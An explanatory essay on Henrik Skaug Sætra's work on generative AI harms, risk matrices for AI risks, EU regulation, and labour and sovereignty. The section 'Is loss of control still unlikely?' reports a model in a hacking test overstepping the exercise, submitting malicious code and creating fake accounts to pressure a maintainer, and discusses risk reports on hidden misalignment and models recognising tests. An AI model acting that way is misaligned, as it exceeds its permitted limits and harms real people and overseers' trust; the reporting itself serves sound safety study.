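# Henrik Skaug Sætra's "Generative AI: Here to stay, but for good?"

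## The 2023 paper and its three levels of harm

In 2023 the Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra published *Generative AI: Here to stay, but for good?* in the journal Technology in Society (volume 75, article 102372). The short, peer-reviewed commentary discusses the harms that generative AI might do. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to a request. ChatGPT, the best known, runs on a large language model, which its developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This account of the paper is based on its abstract and keywords.

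Sætra wrote the paper while companies were releasing generative AI products in quick succession. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and within a month it was the fastest-growing digital service of all time, according to *Ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by the publicly funded Norwegian Consumer Council. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a major investment in the technology and began building it into its search engine. Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, which someone leaked onto a public message board in March. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Open letters about the dangers of AI appeared throughout the spring.

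In a February 2023 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said he had trained in political philosophy, taught environmental ethics, and spent a couple of years advising companies on sustainability at the consultancy KPMG. At the time, he was an associate professor at Østfold University College. By November 2023 the University of Oslo's staff page listed him as associate professor of regenerative technologies. He had published books on big data and liberty (2021) and on AI and the United Nations' development goals (2022). His consulting work is relevant to the commentary because he developed its three levels of harm partly as a tool for company reports.

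### The argument

Sætra starts by arguing that there is little point in discussing whether generative AI will be influential, because people have already found uses for it. The remaining questions are how influential it will be and what harms may arise when people use it to make text and other content.

He then adds a general premise, that technological change entails societal change. If so, one has to ask whether a system shapes, helps bring about, or erodes the "good society", as well as whether it works and satisfies its buyers. The title reflects this question, since "for good" can mean permanently or for the better. Sætra assumes that generative AI is here permanently but leaves open whether it is beneficial.

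Few people would dispute the premise, so it adds little to the argument. Email and the fax machine also changed society. The interesting disagreements are about how much a technology changes society and in which direction, and Sætra needs a standard to judge those. He uses the "good society" but does not define it in the abstract. His interviews from the same year help somewhat. In February he told Pondering AI that a society should first discuss what it wants and what its values are, and only then look for technology that would serve them. At the end of the year, in Pondering AI's *Environmental & Social Sustainability w/ Henrik Skaug Saetra*, he said the starting question was "what sort of society do we want?"

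So the content of the standard seems to come from public discussion, and Sætra does not supply it himself. That is consistent for a political theorist, but it means that two people who want different societies can apply the test to the same chatbot and reach opposite verdicts, and they cannot use the test to settle who is right. In an earlier article, *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2021), he used a more definite standard, the 17 goals for the environment, society and the economy that the United Nations set in 2015. Governments had at least agreed on those goals, though he conceded that they overlook privacy and losses of liberty that fall on everyone equally.

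### Autonomous technology

In the abstract, Sætra calls generative AI "another instance of politically and culturally disruptive autonomous technology". He uses "autonomous technology" in an older sense, best known from *Autonomous Technology* (1977) by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner worried that the things people invented to satisfy their wants had grown so large and complex that they now limited or even determined those wants.

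The idea casts doubt on some comfortable beliefs that Winner spells out: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is a neutral means whose benefit or harm depends on its use. Winner also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means at hand. A modern example would be a ministry that began to plan its reports around what a chatbot writes well.

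The idea that technology moves under its own momentum fits Sætra better in a weak form, in which many people make separate and fairly sensible decisions to use a tool and together bring about a change that none of them chose. A teaching page from Aberystwyth University describes the strong form, in which technology is a self-propelling force that shapes society blindly. If that were true, asking about the good society would be pointless, since nobody could act on the answer. Sætra probably doesn't hold this version, because he argued for societal control of technology in the February interview, and in 2021 he treated AI as one part of a system made up of companies, states and infrastructure.

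Sætra's keywords include "harms", "power" and "inequality". Here too Winner is a precedent, since he opened his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* with the claim that machines and systems can embody specific forms of power and authority. Sætra is more concrete. In his 2022 book, *AI for the Sustainable Development Goals*, he tells the reader to look at who develops AI, who owns it and who has access to it. In the February interview he gave the example of teaching software. A good system could help a great many pupils, but if rich Western countries and China build it, they also collect the profits, and children in Africa may not be able to use it at all. He said that the benefits very often go to individuals, while the major problems affect groups and society.

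### Micro, meso and macro

The micro level covers effects on individuals, the meso level covers effects on groups and organisations, and the macro level covers effects on society as a whole.

The macro level is the hardest to define, but a similar scheme by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha helps clarify it. The Khazanah Research Institute's *Visualising societal harms of artificial intelligence* explains that Smuha separates individual, collective and societal harms. A collective harm is roughly the sum of the harms to a group's members. A societal harm goes beyond that sum, so damage to the democratic process or the rule of law counts even when no particular person can show a loss.

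One example, which is not Sætra's, is a company that lets a chatbot write most of its text, such as letters to customers, product pages and internal reports.

At the micro level, generative AI can help an employee who dreads writing finish the monthly report in an hour. It can also replace a colleague hired to write product pages, or give a customer a fluent but wrong answer about a refund. A trainee who relies on it may send dozens of decent letters without learning to write one.

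At the meso level, the company spends less and answers its post faster. It also comes to depend on the chatbot's supplier, which can raise the price or change the model. After a few years, it may have nobody left who can tell a good draft from a bad one, because it has cut the junior jobs where people used to learn that. Rates fall for freelance copywriters as a group.

The macro level is visible only when we look beyond this one company, whose product pages don't change anyone's picture of the world. If most companies do the same, the web fills with generated text, and people looking things up and developers gathering training data have to work with it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists this "content pollution" among the mechanisms by which generative AI could disrupt the supply of information, and treats concentration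 of power as a separate consequence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) includes the replacement of original work by synthetic work and a growing sameness of style in its own catalogue of harms.

The same decision therefore looks good to the manager who reports a saving and bad to the copywriter, and both are telling the truth. The macro effect also depends on how many other companies do the same, so anyone who makes a macro-level claim should state what they assume about that number.

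Sætra had developed the levels two years before the commentary, in *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals*. There he criticized a 2020 study by Vinuesa and colleagues, who had counted how many subgoals of the 17 UN goals AI could help or hinder. They judged that AI could help with every poverty subgoal and hinder 43% of them. Sætra called this a counting game, since a trivial benefit and a grave threat count equally. Nearly all of the supposed help against poverty also comes indirectly, through economic growth, and relative poverty can rise if that growth goes mainly to people who are already rich. He proposed asking whether each effect was direct or indirect, whether it would in turn affect other goals, and at which of the three levels it occurred. In one of his examples, AI makes farming in rich countries more efficient (meso) but widens the gap between farmers there and farmers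 in poor countries (macro).

Later that year, he gave his own example in *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI*, an article on company reporting that van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) reprinted in *Towards the Sustainability of AI*. A firm installs an AI system to make its workers more efficient. Profit and growth improve at the meso level, but the workers' conditions may get worse at the micro level. If the system is proprietary, so that only some firms can have it, inequality may increase at the macro level.

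The boundaries between levels differ slightly across these texts. In the first 2021 article, growth in a single country can count as meso and differences between countries as macro, whereas a reader of the 2023 abstract would more naturally take a whole country to be the macro level. This is not a serious fault so long as an author states which units each level covers, but without that explanation a label such as "meso-level harm" carries little information.

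### Other ways of sorting the same harms

Most people who classify AI harms sort them by kind. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five types:

- representational harms, such as stereotypes in search results
- allocative harms, where a system withholds jobs, loans or benefits from some groups
- quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some people than for others
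- interpersonal harms, which damage relations between people or communities
- social-system harms, such as growing inequality or a flood of false information

They describe the five as reflecting micro-, meso- and macro-level impacts, so they were aware of the distinction Sætra uses and chose not to organise by it. That was probably the right choice for a product team. If a chatbot writes worse letters in Sámi than in Norwegian, that is a quality-of-service harm, and an engineer can measure it. Classifying it as a meso-level harm too adds that it affects a group, but doesn't help the engineer decide what to fix.

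The Norwegian Consumer Council also sorted harms by kind, under headings that include manipulation, bias, privacy, security, environmental impact and labour. Its aim was legal, and the report goes on to cover data protection, consumer, product safety and competition law. A reader with a privacy complaint can therefore see fairly quickly which rules might apply. Sætra's levels don't offer a similar guide to the law.

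*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024), a review of 167 papers, uses the scheme closest to Sætra's. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products.) It combines groups and society into one social level, divided into communities, relationships and structures, and adds a level for the living environment. Sætra has no separate level for nature. His reporting framework classes greenhouse gas emissions as a macro-level effect, which is workable but makes it easy to treat the climate as one more social problem.

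Their figures also show how far the levels overlap. They found 71 papers that dealt with bias at the individual level and 71 at the social level. For privacy, the counts were 28 and 21. Bias harms both the applicant a system rejects and the group that applicant belongs to, so it should be counted at both levels. Job loss is also hard to assign to a single level. In 2021 Sætra put the effects of automation on workers at the micro level, while *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists job loss among its societal and cultural harms. Both placements are defensible, so it is more useful to consider each harm at every level than to assign it to only one.

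### Likelihood and gravity

Used in that way, the method improves on a simple list. It makes it harder to call a product "AI for good" just because one group of users is happy with it, a mistake Sætra saw in much of the writing on AI and sustainability. It also draws attention to harms that have no obvious victim to report them.

The three-level framework doesn't help assess how likely or how severe a harm is. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time. That rate might be acceptable in a general assistant, but in a mental health service it could be bad enough to keep the product off the market. Both are micro-level harms because an individual reads the offensive reply, so the level does not distinguish them. The framework also provides no way to weigh gains at one level against losses at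 another. In Sætra's example of the efficiency system, the firm gains and the workers lose, and someone still has to decide whether the trade is worth it. Presumably the good society test is meant to guide that decision, but then its vagueness becomes a practical problem.

Sætra criticised Vinuesa and colleagues for giving small and large effects the same weight. This criticism applies to some extent to the 2023 paper, because sorting effects by level does not weight them by size. When he ranked the UN goals by how strongly AI would affect them, he relied on theoretical judgement, arguing that nobody can find empirical evidence for every indirect, long-term consequence. That is reasonable, but a reader who disagrees with his ranking has no measurement to check it against.

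Other researchers have tried to fill this gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes taxonomies that record how severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed, and adds a count of how often different harms occur in real incidents. Such counts are clearly better than guesswork for events like the wrong refund letter. They are probably less useful for the trainee who never learned to write, or for an industry that gradually stops hiring beginners, because these changes happen without a single event that someone would report.

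## How Sætra would weigh and regulate AI risks

Sætra dealt with likelihood and severity more directly in the summer of 2023, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, a commentary with John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway. Sætra and Danaher (2023) argued that people who disagree about AI should use the ordinary methods companies use to manage risk. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears biased software could then at least put both dangers on the same chart.

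### Two open letters and five objections

Two public statements had set off the quarrel. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. The signatories warned of digital minds that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Both statements concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

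Sætra and Danaher list five objections that critics raised:

- the risks are speculative and uncertain
- the warnings divert attention from harms that are already happening
- the letters are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation
- the alarm keeps people from using AI for good
- the signatories are feeding the hype about AI

The American law professor Ryan Calo, for instance, replied that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up existing trends such as inequality and unreliable information. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy" and suspected the May statement was an attempt to weaken the European Union's coming AI Act.

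Only the charge of speculation concerns the size of the danger. The warning could be true even if the suspicion that companies have selfish motives for giving it is right. A method for assessing risk can help with the uncertainty and perhaps with the competition for attention, but it can't do much about distrust.

### Probability and consequence

Sætra and Danaher follow the Institute of Risk Management in defining risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence, which may be good or bad. Before ranking a risk, an assessor considers how large the harm or benefit would be, how severely it would affect the organisation, how likely it is, and how much better it could be controlled. The assessor then plots it on a risk matrix, a chart of likelihood against harm.

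Sætra and Danaher's own matrix covers risks to society as a whole. They place runaway AI that wipes out humanity at low likelihood and very high impact. They rate bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact than extinction. They also consider the environmental effects of data centres very likely, with a medium or low impact compared with a high-emitting activity such as construction. They call all these placements hypothetical and say a proper analysis might change them.

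Sætra and Danaher also cite a 1989 article on risk management, which warns that people fail to notice real existential risks and imagine ones that don't exist. The Center for AI Safety worries that people are overlooking a real danger, while its critics think the danger is imaginary. Risk analysts routinely include unlikely disasters, and in 2021 the US National Intelligence Council listed runaway AI as an existential risk alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. But Sætra and Danaher concede that such threats fit traditional risk management badly, because they are very hard to evaluate and may be impossible to control.

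Two principles then guide what to do with the matrix. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should match its level. Alignment here means treating risks as a whole, so that the response to one fits with the responses to the others. (In AI research the same word usually means giving AI systems goals that match human ones.)

Sætra and Danaher use the example of a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another worries that a business so dependent on energy and carbon has no long-term future. Sensible managers would prepare for both. They see AI in public services the same way. Biased decisions are a present problem, a gradual loss of control over water and electricity supplies is a somewhat more distant one, and an AI system that destroys humanity through those supplies is distant and improbable.

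The analogy is partly persuasive, but the two executives share a budget and a boss, and both want the company to survive. The people arguing about AI have no shared boss to decide how to divide resources among their concerns.

### What a tiny probability does to the result

Extinction is hard to weigh with this method, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose errors by hospital AI systems have a 90% chance of killing 10,000 people over the next decade. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, but its expected deaths over the same decade depend on a guess about its probability.

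| Invented probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Compared with the hospital errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | less than a hundredth |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | slightly fewer |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | about 9 times as many |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | about 9,000 times as many |

The ranking flips at about one in 900,000, and nobody has the data to tell whether the true figure is above or below that. Refining the hospital estimate wouldn't help, since even doubling it would only move the threshold to about one in 440,000. All four rows could go in the same cell of a risk matrix, "low likelihood, very high impact", which hides the problem without solving it.

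If one also counts a trillion people who would otherwise be born in the future, the ranking flips at a much lower probability, roughly one in 110 million. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, object to this kind of reasoning because even a 1% guess, multiplied by an almost endless number of future lives, outweighs any concern limited to the present. They add that such a guess is a personal judgement about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin flip, which anyone can check by repeated trials. Such calculations also tend to leave out rights and dignity because they are hard to count. The table, for example, doesn't include people refused a job by a biased system, since no one knows how many deaths that equals.

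This criticism applies less to Sætra and Danaher than to people who multiply probability by consequence, because their matrix contains no calculation and no future generations. But they define risk as probability combined with consequence, and they don't explain how to combine the two when the consequence is extinction. Proportionality doesn't explain this either, because one has to know the level of a risk before matching the effort to it. On the other hand, a government that ignores a risk because it can't put a number on it is in practice treating the risk as zero.

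### What to do about a risk

Companies have four standard responses to a hazard: tolerate it, treat it by reducing it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher suggest that a company could accept the Center for AI Safety's warning as valid and still tolerate the risk for now. The halt that the Future of Life Institute wanted would be an example of termination. Sætra and Danaher say that transfer is a nice option for corporations but not for society.

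Separating recognition from action is probably the method's most useful feature for the two sides, because a critic can admit that extinction is possible without agreeing to spend anything on it. But a company that tolerates a risk of extinction does so on behalf of everyone else, so Sætra and Danaher also consider society's strategies. These are insurance, law, direct government intervention and self-regulation by companies, which has historically mattered less. Insurance spreads the cost of harms that people accept as unavoidable. Law can make developers liable, which compensates victims and deters carelessness. Governments can go further and ban an activity or order changes.

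These strategies suit bias much better than extinction. No insurer could pay claims after extinction and no court could award damages, although liability for smaller failures might make developers more careful. The main option left for the worst outcomes is to intervene in advance, which companies most want to avoid. Sætra and Danaher use this to explain the suspicion that companies talk gravely about extinction to look responsible enough to avoid intervention.

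### AI safety and AI ethics

People often divide AI risk researchers into two camps. "AI safety" researchers work on extinction and on controlling very capable systems, while "AI ethics" researchers work on bias, discrimination and other present harms. Sætra and Danaher think the split is arbitrary and unnecessary. They argue that the two groups are often discussing different things, since one is largely willing to measure all risks on a common scale, while the other more often sees the choice of what to measure as political.

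That second view is a serious objection to their method. Anyone who fills in a risk matrix has to choose which risks to list and what to compare them with. AI's environmental impact is modest next to that of construction, but a town would rate it differently if a data centre were straining its water supply. Sætra and Danaher accept that assessment is partly political, and ask people to separate how serious a risk is from what follows politically from discussing it. This helps when both sides want to know how serious a risk is, but less when they disagree about which risks to list.

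Some critics reject the common ground. The linguist Emily Bender has argued that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, because they are powerful latecomers who ignore years of earlier criticism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher admit that such critics are unlikely to agree on a risk matrix, but see a chance, "perhaps slim", of a truce over shared aims such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI.

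Whether attention to extinction takes attention away from other harms is partly an empirical question. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that interest in one field can also raise interest in its neighbour. He cites two early studies but says neither is conclusive. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after the open letters, though other events that year, such as the release of GPT-4, could also explain this. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with AI ethics problems. Loi and colleagues point instead to money, such as the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment. That figure doesn't show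 that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

Häggström also objects to the terms "near-term" and "long-term", and he names Sætra and Danaher's paper as an example of their use. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put AI that could transform civilisation about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. Häggström proposes dropping the terms because he thinks it is confusing to call something "long-term" if many experts think it may happen this decade.

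He is right, and the forecasts are not the only problem. A risk matrix has no axis for time, and an event's distance in time is separate from its likelihood, since a distant event can be nearly certain. Sætra and Danaher tend to pair "long-term" with "low probability", so a reader can easily confuse the two.

AlgorithmWatch wants to keep attention on accountability for existing systems. Its proposals include assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights and giving affected communities a say in how it is governed. Loi and colleagues argue that the two perspectives will remain at odds as long as one side's calculations always override the other's concerns. But they are closer to Sætra and Danaher than this suggests, because they take long-term risks seriously and describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy until society can no longer cooperate against existential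 threats. Treating risks as a whole would mean looking for such connections.

### The EU AI Act

When Sætra and Danaher were writing, the EU's AI Act was still a draft, which sorted risks largely by area of use. They saw some sense in that, since AI that controls a water supply needs extra care, but agreed with other scholars that area of use alone was too crude a guide to risk.

Generative AI illustrates the difficulty well, although they don't use it as an example. The same model can write product pages and answer a patient's questions about medicines. Its developer can't know every area where people will use it, and a flaw in the model may appear in all of them.

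The final Act addresses this by adding rules for general-purpose models that apply however the models are used. Developers have had to follow these rules for models released since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The AI Office can now demand technical documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the largest models have additional duties concerning systemic risk. The National Law Review reports that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus left the timetable for all of these rules unchanged.

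The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses, the part that Sætra and Danaher criticised. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is built into a regulated product such as a medical device. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the AI Office alone will supervise a system if the same provider made both the system and the model it runs on. This would normally include a chatbot from a large AI company.

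By December 2026, the EU had partly addressed their criticism. Regulators can examine a model without waiting to see where people use it. But the delayed rules cover areas such as recruitment, where discrimination is most likely to deny someone a job. The stated purpose of the Omnibus was simplification, and nothing in these accounts ties the delay to worries about extinction, though people who feared that talk of extreme risks would crowd out present harms may see the delay as confirmation.

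### Is loss of control still unlikely?

In 2023 Sætra and Danaher could treat an AI system escaping human control as hypothetical. Small versions of this have since occurred. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. Its testers had asked Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model overstepped the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure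 the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations to check whether the model could be excused because it believed everyone involved was simulated. The model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

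This was far from runaway AI, and the testers had removed protections that ordinary users would have met. But it means that "loss of control" no longer fits in one cell of the matrix. Agents have now been shown to ignore the limits people set for them, with low impact so far. Extinction still belongs under "very high impact", but people dispute whether it still belongs under "low likelihood".

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning dangerous behaviour its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on a chain of claims, for example that its models probably have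 no strong hidden capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed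 publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

A low risk rating that depends on limited capability can quickly go out of date. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low for models as of 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Häggström had singled out that ability two years earlier, because AI that does research well could make later progress much faster.

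Better measurement may take a while. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

"Low likelihood" is thus still a fair description of the risk from the models that METR considered, over a short period. Sætra and Danaher used it as a standing label for runaway AI, which is much harder to justify. Their checklist also includes how much room there is to control a risk better, which suggests a way to proceed without a reliable probability. If safety now depends more on what the models can't do than on the safeguards around them, there is a lot of room for better control, and stronger safeguards would help against small failures as well as runaway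 AI.

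## Work, concentrated power and the environment

Sætra has written far more about jobs, inequality and the environment than about loss of control. He repeatedly reaches much the same conclusion about these subjects, that AI has real potential but only political choices can realise it. He made this point in a 2025 Pondering AI interview, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*.

### AI and the UN goals

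*AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals* sorts the UN's 17 goals by how AI is likely to affect them. Sætra put Goal 8 (decent work and economic growth) and Goal 9 (industry, innovation and infrastructure) at the top. He considered innovation AI's most important contribution, because new science and technology make most other goals easier to reach. But this also makes it easy to count the same benefit several times. For example, an enthusiast could list one better crop, bred with AI's help, under innovation, growth, poverty and hunger.

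Sætra was less convinced about growth. Vinuesa and colleagues had judged that AI could help with 92% of the subgoals for work and growth and hinder 33%. Sætra objected, as he had for poverty, that the goal asks for inclusive growth and inequality had risen along with the big technology companies. Technology start-ups in poorer countries often end up with Western owners, which some critics call a new colonialism.

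He also worried about the quality of work, since employers can use AI to watch and manipulate their staff. Danaher, who later wrote about risk with Sætra, had argued that automation might free people from tedious jobs. Sætra answered that this is not the same as creating decent jobs. He expected automation to disrupt the lives of the worst-off unless there was a citizen's salary or an extensive welfare state.

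Sætra also argues that evidence of a good use is often evidence of a bad one. A system that monitors fish stocks can help the authorities prevent overfishing, or help an illegal crew find the fish and avoid the patrol. This is a fair warning against counting only the good use, but the two don't necessarily cancel out, because the authorities may have better data than the crew and can confiscate its boat.

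Later data partly support his ranking. *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* compares the spread of AI with progress on the goals and finds stronger associations for education, clean energy, industrial innovation and cities than for sustainable consumption and climate action. Sætra also ranked innovation high and doubted that AI as it then existed would do much for the climate. But he placed energy among the goals that AI would hardly affect, whereas the later data show one of the stronger associations there.

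These associations don't settle the matter, because a country that can afford a lot of AI can usually also afford good schools and a modern power grid. The same researchers project long-term progress when rapid AI development is combined with a sustainability-oriented path for society and the economy. The regions that start lowest would catch up late but substantially. This projection is more hopeful than Sætra's account, but it assumes the political choices that he thinks are missing.

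### Techno-fixes and techno-solutionism

Techno-solutionism usually means treating social and political problems as if technology alone could solve them. In *Technology and Sustainable Development*, a collection he edited in 2023, Sætra used the pandemic to show that the results can be mixed. Companies launched AI tools to track infections and diagnose patients, with little success. Vaccines worked very well against the worst effects of the virus, but rich countries were considering third and fourth doses when the poorest had hardly begun vaccinating, a problem that a better vaccine would not have solved.

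The following year, Sætra and the American philosopher Evan Selinger took a more conciliatory line. *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (Sætra and Selinger, 2024) argued that "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" had become little more than insults. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who popularised the idea of the technological fix in the 1960s, meant it as praise. He thought it was easier to change a machine than to change people's minds. Some of his proposals were dreadful, such as preventing riots by giving Black Americans air conditioners and free electricity, but others were sensible enough. An older example of a technological fix is the closed streetcar, which stopped passengers from jumping on and falling off after bans and fines had failed.

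Sætra and Selinger define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that makes little use of political power or economic incentives to change behaviour and doesn't require new social norms. Electric cars are one of their examples, because people can keep driving as before. They redefine techno-solutionism as a more ambitious and openly political approach that uses technology to change how people live, which would include replacing government decisions with computer systems. Neither term, as they define it, implies that a proposal is bad.

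Their four criteria are for judging the definitions, for instance whether these are clear and neutral. They offer no detailed test for judging a techno-fix, but suggest asking whether it suits its problem and is consistent with inclusivity, sustainability and social well-being. They add that every remedy, technological or not, has drawbacks, and that treating a symptom is sometimes right even when the cause remains.

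One example is robots that help existing eldercare cope with a shortage of staff. A lifting robot suits the problem well if nurses are injuring their backs by lifting patients, but not if the residents are lonely. Asking about inclusivity also means asking whether only expensive private homes can buy one. The suggested questions are therefore useful, but they don't settle what to do when a robot helps the nurses and leaves the residents with less company.

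The definition is also in slight tension with the 2023 commentary's premise that technological change always entails societal change. If that is true, a remedy that leaves society as it was must be rare. The two can be reconciled, because a techno-fix only has to work without new norms and may still produce them. For example, after ten years of care robots, families might come to think that fewer visits were normal. Someone who calls the robot a fix when it is bought could miss this change.

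By then it may also be hard to reverse. In the 2023 book, Sætra cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can steer a technology fairly easily while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to control. Sætra's answer, which he calls "technorealistic", is to be sceptical of inflated promises and to keep technology under social control.

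### AI as infrastructure

Generative AI may already be at the later stage of that dilemma. In the 2025 interview with Pondering AI, Sætra said the technology was becoming infrastructure that people rely on for work and for contact with each other, much as they rely on an electricity grid. He did not believe it was all hype and would go away, because so many people had found immediate uses for it. He added that they mostly did not yet depend on it for crucial purposes.

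This is a good reason to expect continued demand, but a weaker reason to expect that the same companies will keep supplying the service or that its price will stay the same. Both points matter to an office that has reorganised its work around one chatbot.

For Europe the suppliers are mostly American. Sætra described people who go to work and use Microsoft Office, Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and little that isn't from a US company. Many would say that Europe has no real alternative at scale. He thought this had become a political problem after Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025, when the heads of technology companies attended the inauguration and Vice-President JD Vance told Europeans not to regulate American firms. He also mentioned reports that Microsoft had blocked email accounts at the International Criminal Court. (Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving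 the court.)

These events made Europeans more interested in digital sovereignty, a state's or region's control over the digital systems it depends on. Norwegians had already had a similar debate about Chinese electric buses, which cities would need in an evacuation but which the manufacturer might be able to switch off remotely. Sætra argued that people now ask the same question about American technology, which they had long treated as unproblematic.

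Sætra sees two remedies. Europe can fund research and innovation to develop regional alternatives, or regulate foreign services well enough to make them safe to use, for example by requiring that European data stay in Europe.

The remedies protect against different risks. A rule about where data are stored can protect a patient's records, but it won't keep the service running if the supplier withdraws it. A European supplier would be less exposed to decisions in Washington, though it might still need American chips, and it could raise its prices like any other monopolist. Sætra suggests that large public buyers of vehicles could insist on products that work without a connection to the manufacturer. A hospital could similarly ask for a language model that it can run on its own computers. The hospital would still need people to maintain the model, but nobody could switch it off from abroad.

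Sætra does not expect companies to solve these problems out of goodwill. In February 2023 he said on Pondering AI that firms exist to make money and that this was fine, as long as regulation prevents the worst conduct and rewards good conduct. He worried that the technology sector had most of the expertise and spent heavily on lobbying, while promoting ethical checklists as a substitute for law.

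His views on the form of the law are less clear. At the end of 2023 he complained to Pondering AI that rules specific to generative AI would always lag behind the latest product, and asked for simpler, technology-neutral regulation. By 2025 he said the EU had been going in the right direction with the AI Act, although the Act has special rules for general-purpose models. He also praised the Digital Markets Act, which deals with the power of very large platforms. That law is closer to what he had asked for, because a company can have too much power whatever technology it sells.

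### Evidence from work

In the late-2023 interview, Sætra expected generative AI to change many jobs and remove some. He accepted that in 10 or 20 years people might think the change had been worth it. He worried about the time in between, especially in the United States, where people who lose their jobs have less of a safety net. He compared these workers to the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought the machines of the first Industrial Revolution.

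*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the best studies of the subject, is more encouraging, at least about people who keep their jobs. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant, which read the conversation with the customer and suggested replies the agent could use or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and became both faster and better. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

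The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it. If productivity had risen because customers were asking easier questions, it should have risen in both groups. The comparison makes it reasonable to say that the AI caused the improvement.

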